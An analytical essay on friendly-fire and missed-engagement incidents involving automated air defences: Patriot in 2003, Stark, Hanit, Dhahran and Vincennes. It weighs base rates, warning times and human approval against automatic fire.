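The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery that shot it down was still waiting for its communications set to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It could send the encrypted IFF query, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

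As the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer, so they fired. Their missile struck the jet at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007) says it had less than ten seconds. Neither account explains the difference, which matters because a crew with a minute can repeat a query or watch what the track does next. The inquiry thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

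The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The airmen couldn't follow the procedure for flying without IFF because they didn't know theirs had failed.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the battery's isolation and the jet's route, which planners had set without allowing for where the Patriots were. It criticized the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as very broad, because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide when they could have used the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria identify more real missiles, including unexpected types, but also mistake more descending jets for missiles.

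*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence by the crew, because they had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied, and counted the rules among the causes.

### The F-16

Two days later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar without hurting any Americans, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the jet as an enemy.

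Each side fired, or prepared to fire, because it had misidentified the other. The pilot believed he was facing an enemy missile system. He had reason to be nervous, since a Patriot had just destroyed the Tornado and his jet was now in the same position. The Army lost the use of a radar, at least for a time, to the kind of weapon that Patriot crews were expecting from Iraq.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, a British group captain told reporters that the Americans had changed Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". Commanders had added a restraint, apparently because they wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley (2017) writes that batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The computer could then process a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

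On the night of 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. According to Central Command's findings, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators at both batteries and the command post more confident that they were tracking a missile.

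Their confidence rested on the assumption that each radar was detecting the missile independently. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. If each radar showed a friendly jet as a missile once in 1,000 passes, and the errors were independent, both would do so together only once in a million passes. But if interference between the radars caused the errors, the second would often show the false missile whenever the first did, so its agreement would add little evidence that the missile was real.

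The tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush. The Washington Post's summary instead describes the command post as ordering the launch of two missiles, which was the order's practical effect.

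There was no ballistic missile for the Patriots to hit. Hawley thinks that when the PAC-3's seeker switched on and searched the area, it found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, reported seeing two missiles and died about six seconds later.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account of the crews. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed Army sources for that night. The battalion's data recorders were not working, and some details will probably stay uncertain. His sources said operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The Patriot missiles launched before anyone in the front battery had done so.

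About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen began showing White's companion jet as a missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time, and after looking at the flight data they held fire.

Before the invasion, a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles, but nobody told the batteries in Kuwait. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were watching what looked like an incoming missile but was actually a Navy F/A-18.

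### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

A system can make very few mistakes per aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of its engagements. With invented figures, suppose that the enemy fires 10 missiles during a campaign while friendly aircraft pass a battery 10,000 times. The software recognises 95 percent of the missiles, and it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only 0.1 percent of passes. It then raises

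10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false ones.

About half the alarms are false, although the software classifies 99.9 percent of friendly passes correctly. In general, if there are *H* hostile objects and *N* friendly passes, and the software detects a share *d* of the hostile objects and misclassifies a share *e* of the friendly passes, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

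*dH* / (*dH* + *eN*).

The base rate is the hostile share of everything that passes, *H* / (*H* + *N*). If it stayed the same, the designers would have to cut misclassification to roughly one friendly pass in 9,500 to make nine alarms in ten genuine. If the enemy instead fired 1,000 missiles during the same 10,000 friendly passes, the original software would raise 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99 percent of alarms would be genuine. With the same software, only about half the alarms would be genuine in a war with few missiles and many friendly jets.

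Iraq in 2003 was that second sort of war. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements, and gave the ratio as about 4,000 to 1. With 60 American and allied fire units deployed, Patriots had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, by the Board's estimate. If there were two million, the two wrongful engagements would amount to one error in a million observations, but they made up nearly a fifth of the American engagements.

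Whether a crew should fire depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as the base rate. Under the rule in the opening section, a crew that gives a target a 49 percent chance of being hostile should shoot if letting a missile through would do slightly more harm than downing a friendly jet. Patriot crews near Karbala had been briefed to expect chemical warheads, and one landing among thousands of troops would be far worse than the loss of one aircraft. If their alarms had been right 49 percent of the time, firing would have been easy to defend. The Tornado case is different because an anti-radiation missile would have threatened mainly the radar and its crew, and the inquiry thought the software's criteria for identifying one were much broader than the Iraqi threat warranted.

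### What the American inquiries found

The Defense Science Board named three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF, which identifies friendly aircraft, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes did not reliably share what they detected, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

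Some of the IFF trouble had mundane causes. Patriot's IFF processor sat at the base of the radar unit, where crews had a history of accidentally kicking it. UPI describes an Army maintenance flyer that told them to keep their feet away from it. According to the Army briefing in Government Executive, aircraft transponders failed because so many units were querying them that they became overloaded.

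Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the work by Hawley's team, had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team's answer began with the designers, who had automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the developers did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach crews' training or procedures.

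Training made things worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills", in which crews practised a fixed sequence until they could perform it quickly. These drills taught them little about recognising a false target. Hawley quotes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

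The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director over the F/A-18 shootdown, because he had enough evidence after launch to abort the missiles. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them and the board was judging them with hindsight.

Raytheon's spokesman, however, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, and nothing the inquiries found contradicts it. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy 2013) analyzes the Tornado shootdown using a theory of accidents in which each part of a system can meet its specification while the parts interact dangerously. A weapon that meets its specification but shoots down allied jets is still unreliable for its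 users, because they have to operate it in skies full of allied jets.

### Losing the authority to fire

Besides killing three people and destroying two aircraft, the shootdowns led the Air Force to restrict when Patriot units could fire. The units operated under Air Force control, and after the F/A-18's loss the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire on their own decision, even in self-defence. Its controlling authority had to approve each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". The United States had deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units. They made no further launches in the campaign, and Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas they were guarding.

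The new restriction was severe, and the force imposed it on itself because it could no longer trust the weapon. If Iraq had kept firing, soldiers might have died because they lacked a defence that had stopped nine missiles out of nine. Air Force pilots had to share the sky with Patriot, and the previous change to the rules had not protected White, though an advocate of speed could still argue that the Air Force overreacted. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority in 2017 to approve Patriot's shots.

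Pilots were already having to evade Patriot batteries before the Air Force acted. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. They dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and frantically asked controllers to make the battery break its lock. In his last email to his family, White wrote that avoiding Patriot batteries was one of the things he had to manage on each flight.

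The batteries also suffered from their crews' mistrust of the system. Riggs's sources said that on the day after White's death, the battery involved had lost contact with its command post when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had authority to shoot in those circumstances, but they did not trust the system and held fire. They were probably right, because the tracks seem to have been friendly aircraft. But if a real missile had been among them, the officers would have let it through. Frequent false alarms can therefore also cause missed engagements, once crews learn to ignore the system.

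### The case for automatic fire

Patriot's record against missiles gives its defenders a good answer to much of this. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, the board considered the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Riggs reports that commanders credited Patriot with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters of the 101st Airborne Division in the first engagement over Kuwait. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives during the war, and he hoped that the response to the shootdowns would not slow later operations.

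Spring's figure is a guess, but it is not absurd. A single Scud that Patriot failed to stop killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in 1991. If one of the nine Iraqi missiles had hit a crowded camp, it could have killed many more people than the two mistaken engagements did. Judged only by lives, using Patriot as the Army did in 2003 was therefore probably better than not using it at all.

The Army had other choices. A Pentagon official defended the automatic mode to UPI, saying there is no time to involve people against ballistic missiles, but added that crews could "create a fence so no aircraft can be a target". Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriots were allowed to fire at any aircraft when Iraq's air force never took off. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, so they don't justify the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles that led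 a Patriot to shoot down the Tornado.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the harder case, because the battery that killed White was in the mode used to defend against ballistic missiles. A restriction on engaging aircraft would not have helped once the radars had falsely detected a missile. Checking the target's speed, which the console already allowed, might have helped, as might launchers that could be made ready without firing.

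Hawley himself supports automatic fire against large salvoes of missiles, because operators who insisted on approving each shot could not keep up. He warns that crews can trust automation too little as well as too much.

### More control, or better-trained control?

The Defense Science Board proposed more operator involvement. Coyle agreed, and thought operators could have more say without adding much time. The incidents give this mixed support. The crew that fired on the Tornado already had the decision to fire and made the wrong one. The second look before White's death failed because the person taking it misunderstood what his order would do. An extra approval step would not have helped much in either case if the people giving approval had believed what the screen showed.

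The table continues the invented example of 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly passes. Here, a skilled operator rejects nine in ten false alarms but also one in 20 real missiles.

| Who decides | Missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft fired on | Share of shots at real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer, or an operator who approves everything | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| A skilled operator with enough time | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
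| A skilled operator who is too late for a third of the missiles | 6.0 | 1 | 86% |

An operator who approves everything doesn't change the outcome but can be blamed for it. A skilled operator prevents most of the mistaken shots but lets through half a missile more on average, which is worth accepting unless letting a missile through is at least about 19 times as bad as firing on a friendly aircraft. If the operator is often too late, automatic fire becomes the better choice once letting a missile through is about 2.6 times as bad. The value of human control therefore depends heavily on how much time the crew has, and against short-range ballistic missiles a force may prefer automatic fire even with excellent crews.

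Crews had more time to deal with aircraft than they used. UPI describes a simulation, presented at a testing workshop in 1995, in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds and hostile ones for at least 90. If crews waited 60 seconds after acquiring a target, fratricide fell by 86 percent and no additional enemy aircraft got through. This is a rare case of a restraint with a measured benefit and no measured loss. However, the result comes from one simulation, and it doesn't cover ballistic missiles that land before the 60 seconds are up. An enemy who learned of the rule might also copy the friendly pattern.

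*Machine Failing* argues that better crews would probably not have reduced the risk much, because faulty identification left them little time or information to overrule the computer. It proposes changing how the Pentagon develops software. Users gave their comments at the end of a fixed sequence, when changing the design was too expensive. Hawley recalled one early Patriot control so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

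That explanation fits the Tornado fairly well, given the dead IFF set and the missing codes, but the battery that spared White's companion is evidence against it. That battery had the same software and the same false missile on its screen, yet its officers checked data the system already held and overrode both the computer and an order. They were further from the front and had more time, so it is hard to say how much their skill mattered. Riggs reports that Raytheon's trainer with the battalion could not get the system to reproduce the false missiles, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

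Hawley has become less hopeful about training over the years. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. But he also thinks people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. He is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be.

### What changed, and what came back

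The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, and Hawley considers this perhaps the most important change. It added the 2003 incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also replaced the improvised use of standby. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which lets launchers stay ready but prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. For the command post, the Army designed a fire coordination centre modelled on the combat information centres in the Navy's Aegis cruisers, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van.

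In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults from the war. Hawley watched the test unit prepare for months and saw crews complete their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to troops mostly did not address the human problems.

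The crew's poor preparation makes the result hard to interpret. A crew that has not mastered new software may fail with it even if the software is sound, so the test shows how the changes worked with the crew the Army provided, but not how well they would have worked with a well-prepared one. After a later Patriot test, Gilmore, then the Pentagon's testing director, reported that the system's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

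Hawley's team also ran a demonstration in which expert operators coached crews through progressively harder cases. It went well by the team's own measures, and units became able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. Soldiers still rotated out of Patriot control stations before becoming fully proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

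## Air defences that fired too late or not at all

Officials who want faster weapons have their strongest argument in naval defence. A sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon until it is little more than a minute from the ship. Such missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in 1987 and the Israeli warship *Hanit* in 2006, and neither crew fired at them. On land, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in 1991. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite error in 1988 and shot down an airliner.

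### How much warning a ship gets

Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so a radar sees about as far as it would in straight lines on an earth a third larger, with a radius *R* of roughly 8,500 kilometres. From a height *h*, the horizon is √(2*Rh*) away. A radar *h*₁ metres above the sea can therefore see an object at *h*₂ metres out to a distance, in kilometres, of

*D* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

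If the radar is at 20 metres and the missile at three, *D* is 25.6 kilometres. An Exocet, the French missile that hit *Stark*, flies at about 310 metres a second and covers that distance in 82 seconds. Raising the radar to 80 metres, far higher than a frigate could carry it, would still give less than two and a half minutes of warning.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the radar needs ten seconds to confirm that it is tracking something real. Suppose also that the ship's own missiles fly at 800 metres a second and must hit the attacker at least five kilometres away, to leave room for a second attempt with a gun that reaches two kilometres.

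| | Subsonic missile (310 m/s) | Supersonic missile (800 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 82 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Left for the decision to launch | 50 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Time the gun has to shoot | 6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Fifty seconds is enough to approve a shot if a trained operator is at the console, expects an attack and has authority to fire, but not if the operator must first find the captain and explain the situation. If several missiles arrive together and the operator takes 15 seconds over each, approval for the fourth comes after a minute, which is too late. Approving each shot is barely feasible against even one supersonic missile, and once the missile is within the gun's range, nobody can usefully approve a burst.

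These limits apply only to low-flying targets. The same radar can detect an aircraft flying at 3,000 metres from more than 240 kilometres away, so a crew watching an aircraft usually has minutes, as the crews of *Stark* and *Vincennes* did.

### USS *Stark*, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at *Stark*, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated for the Navy. The timeline of the last eleven minutes comes from his findings, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released with his opinions blacked out. The ranges come from an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

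- **8:58 pm:** *Stark*'s radar picks up the jet 70 miles away. A radar plane has been reporting it for about an hour.
- **9:02:** An operator tells the officer running the combat information centre that the jet will pass within four nautical miles.
- **9:03:** The operator asks permission to warn the pilot by radio. The officer answers, "No, wait".
- **9:05:** The jet turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody in the centre notices.
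- **9:07:** The pilot fires the first Exocet from 22.5 nautical miles.
- **9:08:** The ship radios the jet for the first time. The pilot fires again.
- **9:09:** The first missile hits, and the second follows within 30 seconds.

No rule stopped the crew from defending the ship. Their orders gave the captain the right and the duty to do so, and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp concluded that the rules allowed *Stark* to warn the jet and, if it ignored the warning, to defend herself before it fired.

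The crew were unprepared because they assumed that the jet would fly past. The sailor who operated a fire-control radar and the Phalanx, a radar-guided close-in gun, had gone to the toilet. One ensign was covering two posts, and had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair at the weapons console. The Phalanx stayed on standby throughout. An operator had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because it went off too easily and distracted him. Nobody armed the chaff launchers until the last minute, and it took a sailor 45 seconds because he had to go up on deck.

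The destroyer *Coontz* had met a similar jet three days earlier. When it came within 39 miles, her crew asked the pilot for identification, turned the ship so that her weapons could fire at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The encounter shows that a crew could use all the available time without firing at anyone, though it doesn't prove that these steps would have saved *Stark*, because the pilot never turned towards *Coontz*. Under the firing rule in the opening section, the threshold for a precaution such as arming chaff is close to zero, because a false alarm harms nobody.

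The Naval Institute's analysis gives critics of restraint a better argument. Iraq was "practically an ally", its jets flew over American ships every day, and commanders in the Gulf worried about shooting one down by mistake. The rules gave captains the authority to act early, but authority "does not equal expectation", and briefings may have left them reluctant to use it. This explanation is plausible, though *Coontz* served in the same force, which counts against it.

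A looser rule on aircraft would not obviously have been an improvement either. Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American, so a captain who fired at every approaching Iraqi jet would nearly always have been wrong. Letting the gun fire automatically at missiles would have carried little risk, because almost nothing friendly flies towards a warship at 310 metres a second, a few metres above the sea. But it is uncertain whether the gun would have worked, because a wiring fault made it fail a test intermittently, nobody had fired it for eight weeks, and the missiles came in near the edge of its field of fire.

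### INS *Hanit*, 2006

A restraint did help to keep the defences of the Israeli warship *Hanit* from firing. On 14 July 2006, early in Israel's war with Hezbollah, a C-802 missile fired from the Lebanese shore hit the ship off Beirut and killed four sailors. *Hanit* carried Barak, a system that can shoot down such missiles. Greenberg reported in an early account in *Inquiry* that the navy had kept the automatic interception system off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Navy sources said they would have turned it on if they had known that Hezbollah had the missile.

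The final inquiry complicated that explanation. The Jerusalem Post reports that an officer had deactivated Barak about an hour before the attack without telling the captain. An earlier account published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2006) apparently blamed the captain himself. *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* (Greenberg) reports that the crew also failed to tell the captain about a malfunction in a main radar, which would have kept the ship from sailing if anyone had found it in port.

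These decisions rested on an intelligence failure. Military intelligence said it had told the navy about the missiles in 2003, but the warning never reached the ships. On the morning of the attack, an officer raised the possibility of a missile attack, and his seniors called it "imaginary and groundless". Switching off a system that might shoot down Israeli pilots would have been sensible if there had been no chance of such an attack. The officer responsible for switching it off in effect weighed the two risks, but he badly underestimated the risk from missiles.

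The navy's commander, David Ben Bashat, argued that the missile would have hit anyway, because two other ships detected it and mistook it for returning Israeli jets. That suggests a crew approving each shot would have held fire. An automatic system might have engaged the missile, which weakens his argument, though it might also have engaged returning jets. A safeguard against friendly fire therefore did contribute to the deaths on *Hanit*, but the navy would probably have relaxed it if it had had better intelligence.

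Katz reports in *Halutz won't oust Navy officers* that the military reprimanded several officers, including the captain, but dismissed none, not even the one who had switched Barak off.

### The clock at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery defending the area did not fire, although no rule or operator prevented it from firing. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

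The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number and multiplied by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The system tracked a missile by predicting where it would be next and ignoring everything outside the range gate, a small region around that point. A timing error moved the gate. GAO's figures assume a missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second.

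| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery at Dhahran never fired at the Scud because of a clock error that grew the longer the system ran. After about 20 hours, the error was large enough that an incoming missile would fall outside the area the radar was searching. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar looked in the wrong place and the computer never identified a target. Switching to automatic fire would therefore have made no difference. With an accurate clock, the battery would have had a chance to intercept the Scud, though it might still have missed.

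The fault arose because Patriot's designers had built it to move often and run for a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf it sat still for days. Israeli crews found the drift by running data recorders on their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software within five days. On the 21st it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for days. The new software reached Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the Scud hit.

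The repair was written in five days and was one of six software changes during the conflict, which supporters of learning in the field can cite as evidence. But a long trial run before the war could have exposed the error, and the Army carried out an endurance test only afterwards. A rule to restart the computer every eight hours would also have worked, because restarting reset its clock. Each restart took at most 90 seconds, so the battery would have lost less than five minutes of readiness a day, and the restraint would have made it more effective.

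### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

After the attack on *Stark*, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that the new version made clear that captains "do not have to be shot at before responding". The revision encouraged captains to fire earlier, but Sharp had already found the old rules sufficient, and the new ones did little about the empty posts and inattention that had left *Stark* undefended.

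On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters according to *Machine Failing*. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system of radar, computers and missiles. Its tapes recorded both the flight and how the crew used their consoles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares these recordings with what the crew believed.

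| | What the sensors recorded | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, which airliners use, throughout | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Course | Inside the airway, 3.35 nautical miles from its centre line | Veering off into an attack |

An operator had aimed his IFF query at the airport, and the equipment did not follow the airliner as it moved. He saw one real military reply, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and mistakenly announced that the airliner was an F-14. Aegis had not classified the airliner, because it could not identify types of aircraft.

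The reports of a descent are harder to explain. One sailor repeatedly called out a falling altitude, eventually shouting, though his own console showed a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit new information to the event they expect. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He told investigators that the data had meant nothing to him and that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

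#### How far the display was to blame

Aegis's main display, spread across four large screens, could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. An officer had to read the altitude from a small readout, and compare numbers taken at different times to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. *Machine Failing* quotes Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served in combat. He had pressed for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing, and ended up "literally screaming" at his boss. The Navy reviewed the software specification in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

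A change of track number may also have misled the crew. *Vincennes* at first labelled the airliner 4474, but Aegis later merged that track with one from another ship and changed the number to 4131, without alerting anyone. The old number may then have passed to a US Navy aircraft descending to land on a carrier, in which case anyone who asked about 4474 would have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. This reconstruction is disputed. Another theory is that the sailor misread the shrinking distance as a shrinking altitude. A clear arrow pointing up or down would have made either mistake less likely.

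Testing had also been too easy. *Machine Failing* cites a GAO report which found that Aegis crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of a test attack. The interviews for that report ended before the shootdown. Such tests would not have shown how people read the display when surprised in the middle of another battle.

The display made the error easier to make and harder to catch, but it doesn't fully explain why Rogers fired. Crowe thought the altitude report probably wasn't decisive, because even without any of the mistakes the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, the decisive factor was the presumption that an unidentified aircraft was attacking, and a better display would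 have helped only if the crew had been willing to change their minds based on what it showed.

That presumption was questionable even for an F-14. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 125 of these challenges and airliners for two, so a crew could reasonably expect an aircraft it was challenging to be military. The gunboat battle also raised the odds of an attack, and Iranian fighters had taken off during an earlier clash in April. But a military aircraft was not necessarily attacking, and Iran's air force had not made a confirmed attack on shipping since February.

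Under the firing rule, how sure Rogers needed to be depended on how many deaths each mistake could cause. If firing wrongly would kill 290 people on an airliner and holding fire wrongly would kill 37 on the ship, as on *Stark*, he needed to be 89 percent sure (290/327) that the aircraft was hostile. If a hit might have killed 400 sailors, the threshold was about 42 percent. Rogers's advisers had told him that the aircraft was a fighter, so he did not weigh the 290 lives.

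He did show some restraint. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited because the aircraft was not emitting military radar signals. His ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and an airliner could not hear those sent on the military frequency. He made his own decision in less than a minute, but he still had time for the most important check, looking at the altitude readout, which would have taken a few seconds.

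The officers who had not fired were punished more heavily. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that *Stark*'s captain and weapons officer received reprimands and left the Navy. After the airliner was shot down, Crist wrote a letter of censure to Rogers's air-defence adviser, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. There were reasons to treat the cases differently, but a captain comparing them could conclude that firing was safer for his career.

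### Aegis and Patriot compared

Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things automatically, but the Navy and the Army use them differently, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With either system, people can identify each track by hand or let the computer do it. The computer can pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

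The Navy divides these functions into rules called doctrines, which a ship can switch on separately. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area. Another assigns an aircraft an identity based on its position, speed, course and IFF reply. Under a setting called Auto-Special, the system fires automatically at anything that meets preset limits. The captain therefore decides in advance what the computer may do, and can allow automatic fire at one kind of target while keeping the decision over others. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and their training stresses that equipment can fail. By contrast, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training emphasised drills.

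Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting people, and that either approach can end in disaster. *Vincennes* fits that conclusion in one respect. The computer had the right altitude, but people relayed the wrong one, and the adviser explicitly trusted his colleagues over the data. A person approved the shot, and a superior officer had agreed to the plan several minutes earlier, which is probably about as much human approval as seven minutes allowed.

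The incident is otherwise only a loose example of bias against automation. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe stated that it could not identify aircraft types. The system recorded a climb and an IFF code from which people could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner. The crew did not distrust machines in general, since they accepted one stray electronic reply. They did so while ignoring steady, better evidence, which looks more like attachment to a first impression than bias against automation.

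A military that leaves the decision to people can still set a low threshold for firing. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual on what sailors should do when they get no correct IFF reply and have little time: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

The comparison can't show which service makes fewer mistakes. An Aegis cruiser has a large team and a captain in the room, while only two soldiers work the weapon consoles in a Patriot control station, and nobody has published how often each system tracks friendly aircraft without incident. Aegis also failed again in December 2024, a month after the study appeared, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

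### Limits set in advance

The warning-time calculation supports the critics of restraint on an important point. If a person must approve each shot, a ship can be lost when missiles come over the horizon in large numbers or at supersonic speed. For close defence against such missiles, a force is probably better off letting the weapon fire by itself, and there is a good case for exempting these defences from any general requirement for human approval of each shot.

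A captain can allow automatic fire at missiles like the Exocet and keep control over everything else the ship might shoot at. Suppose he allows it only at objects that fly below 50 metres, move faster than 250 metres a second and are closing on the ship from within 15 kilometres. An Exocet meets all these conditions. Flight 655 was at about 4,100 metres and flying at 197 metres a second, so it was too high and too slow to meet them. The captain would still have had to decide for himself whether to fire on the airliner, with minutes to do it.

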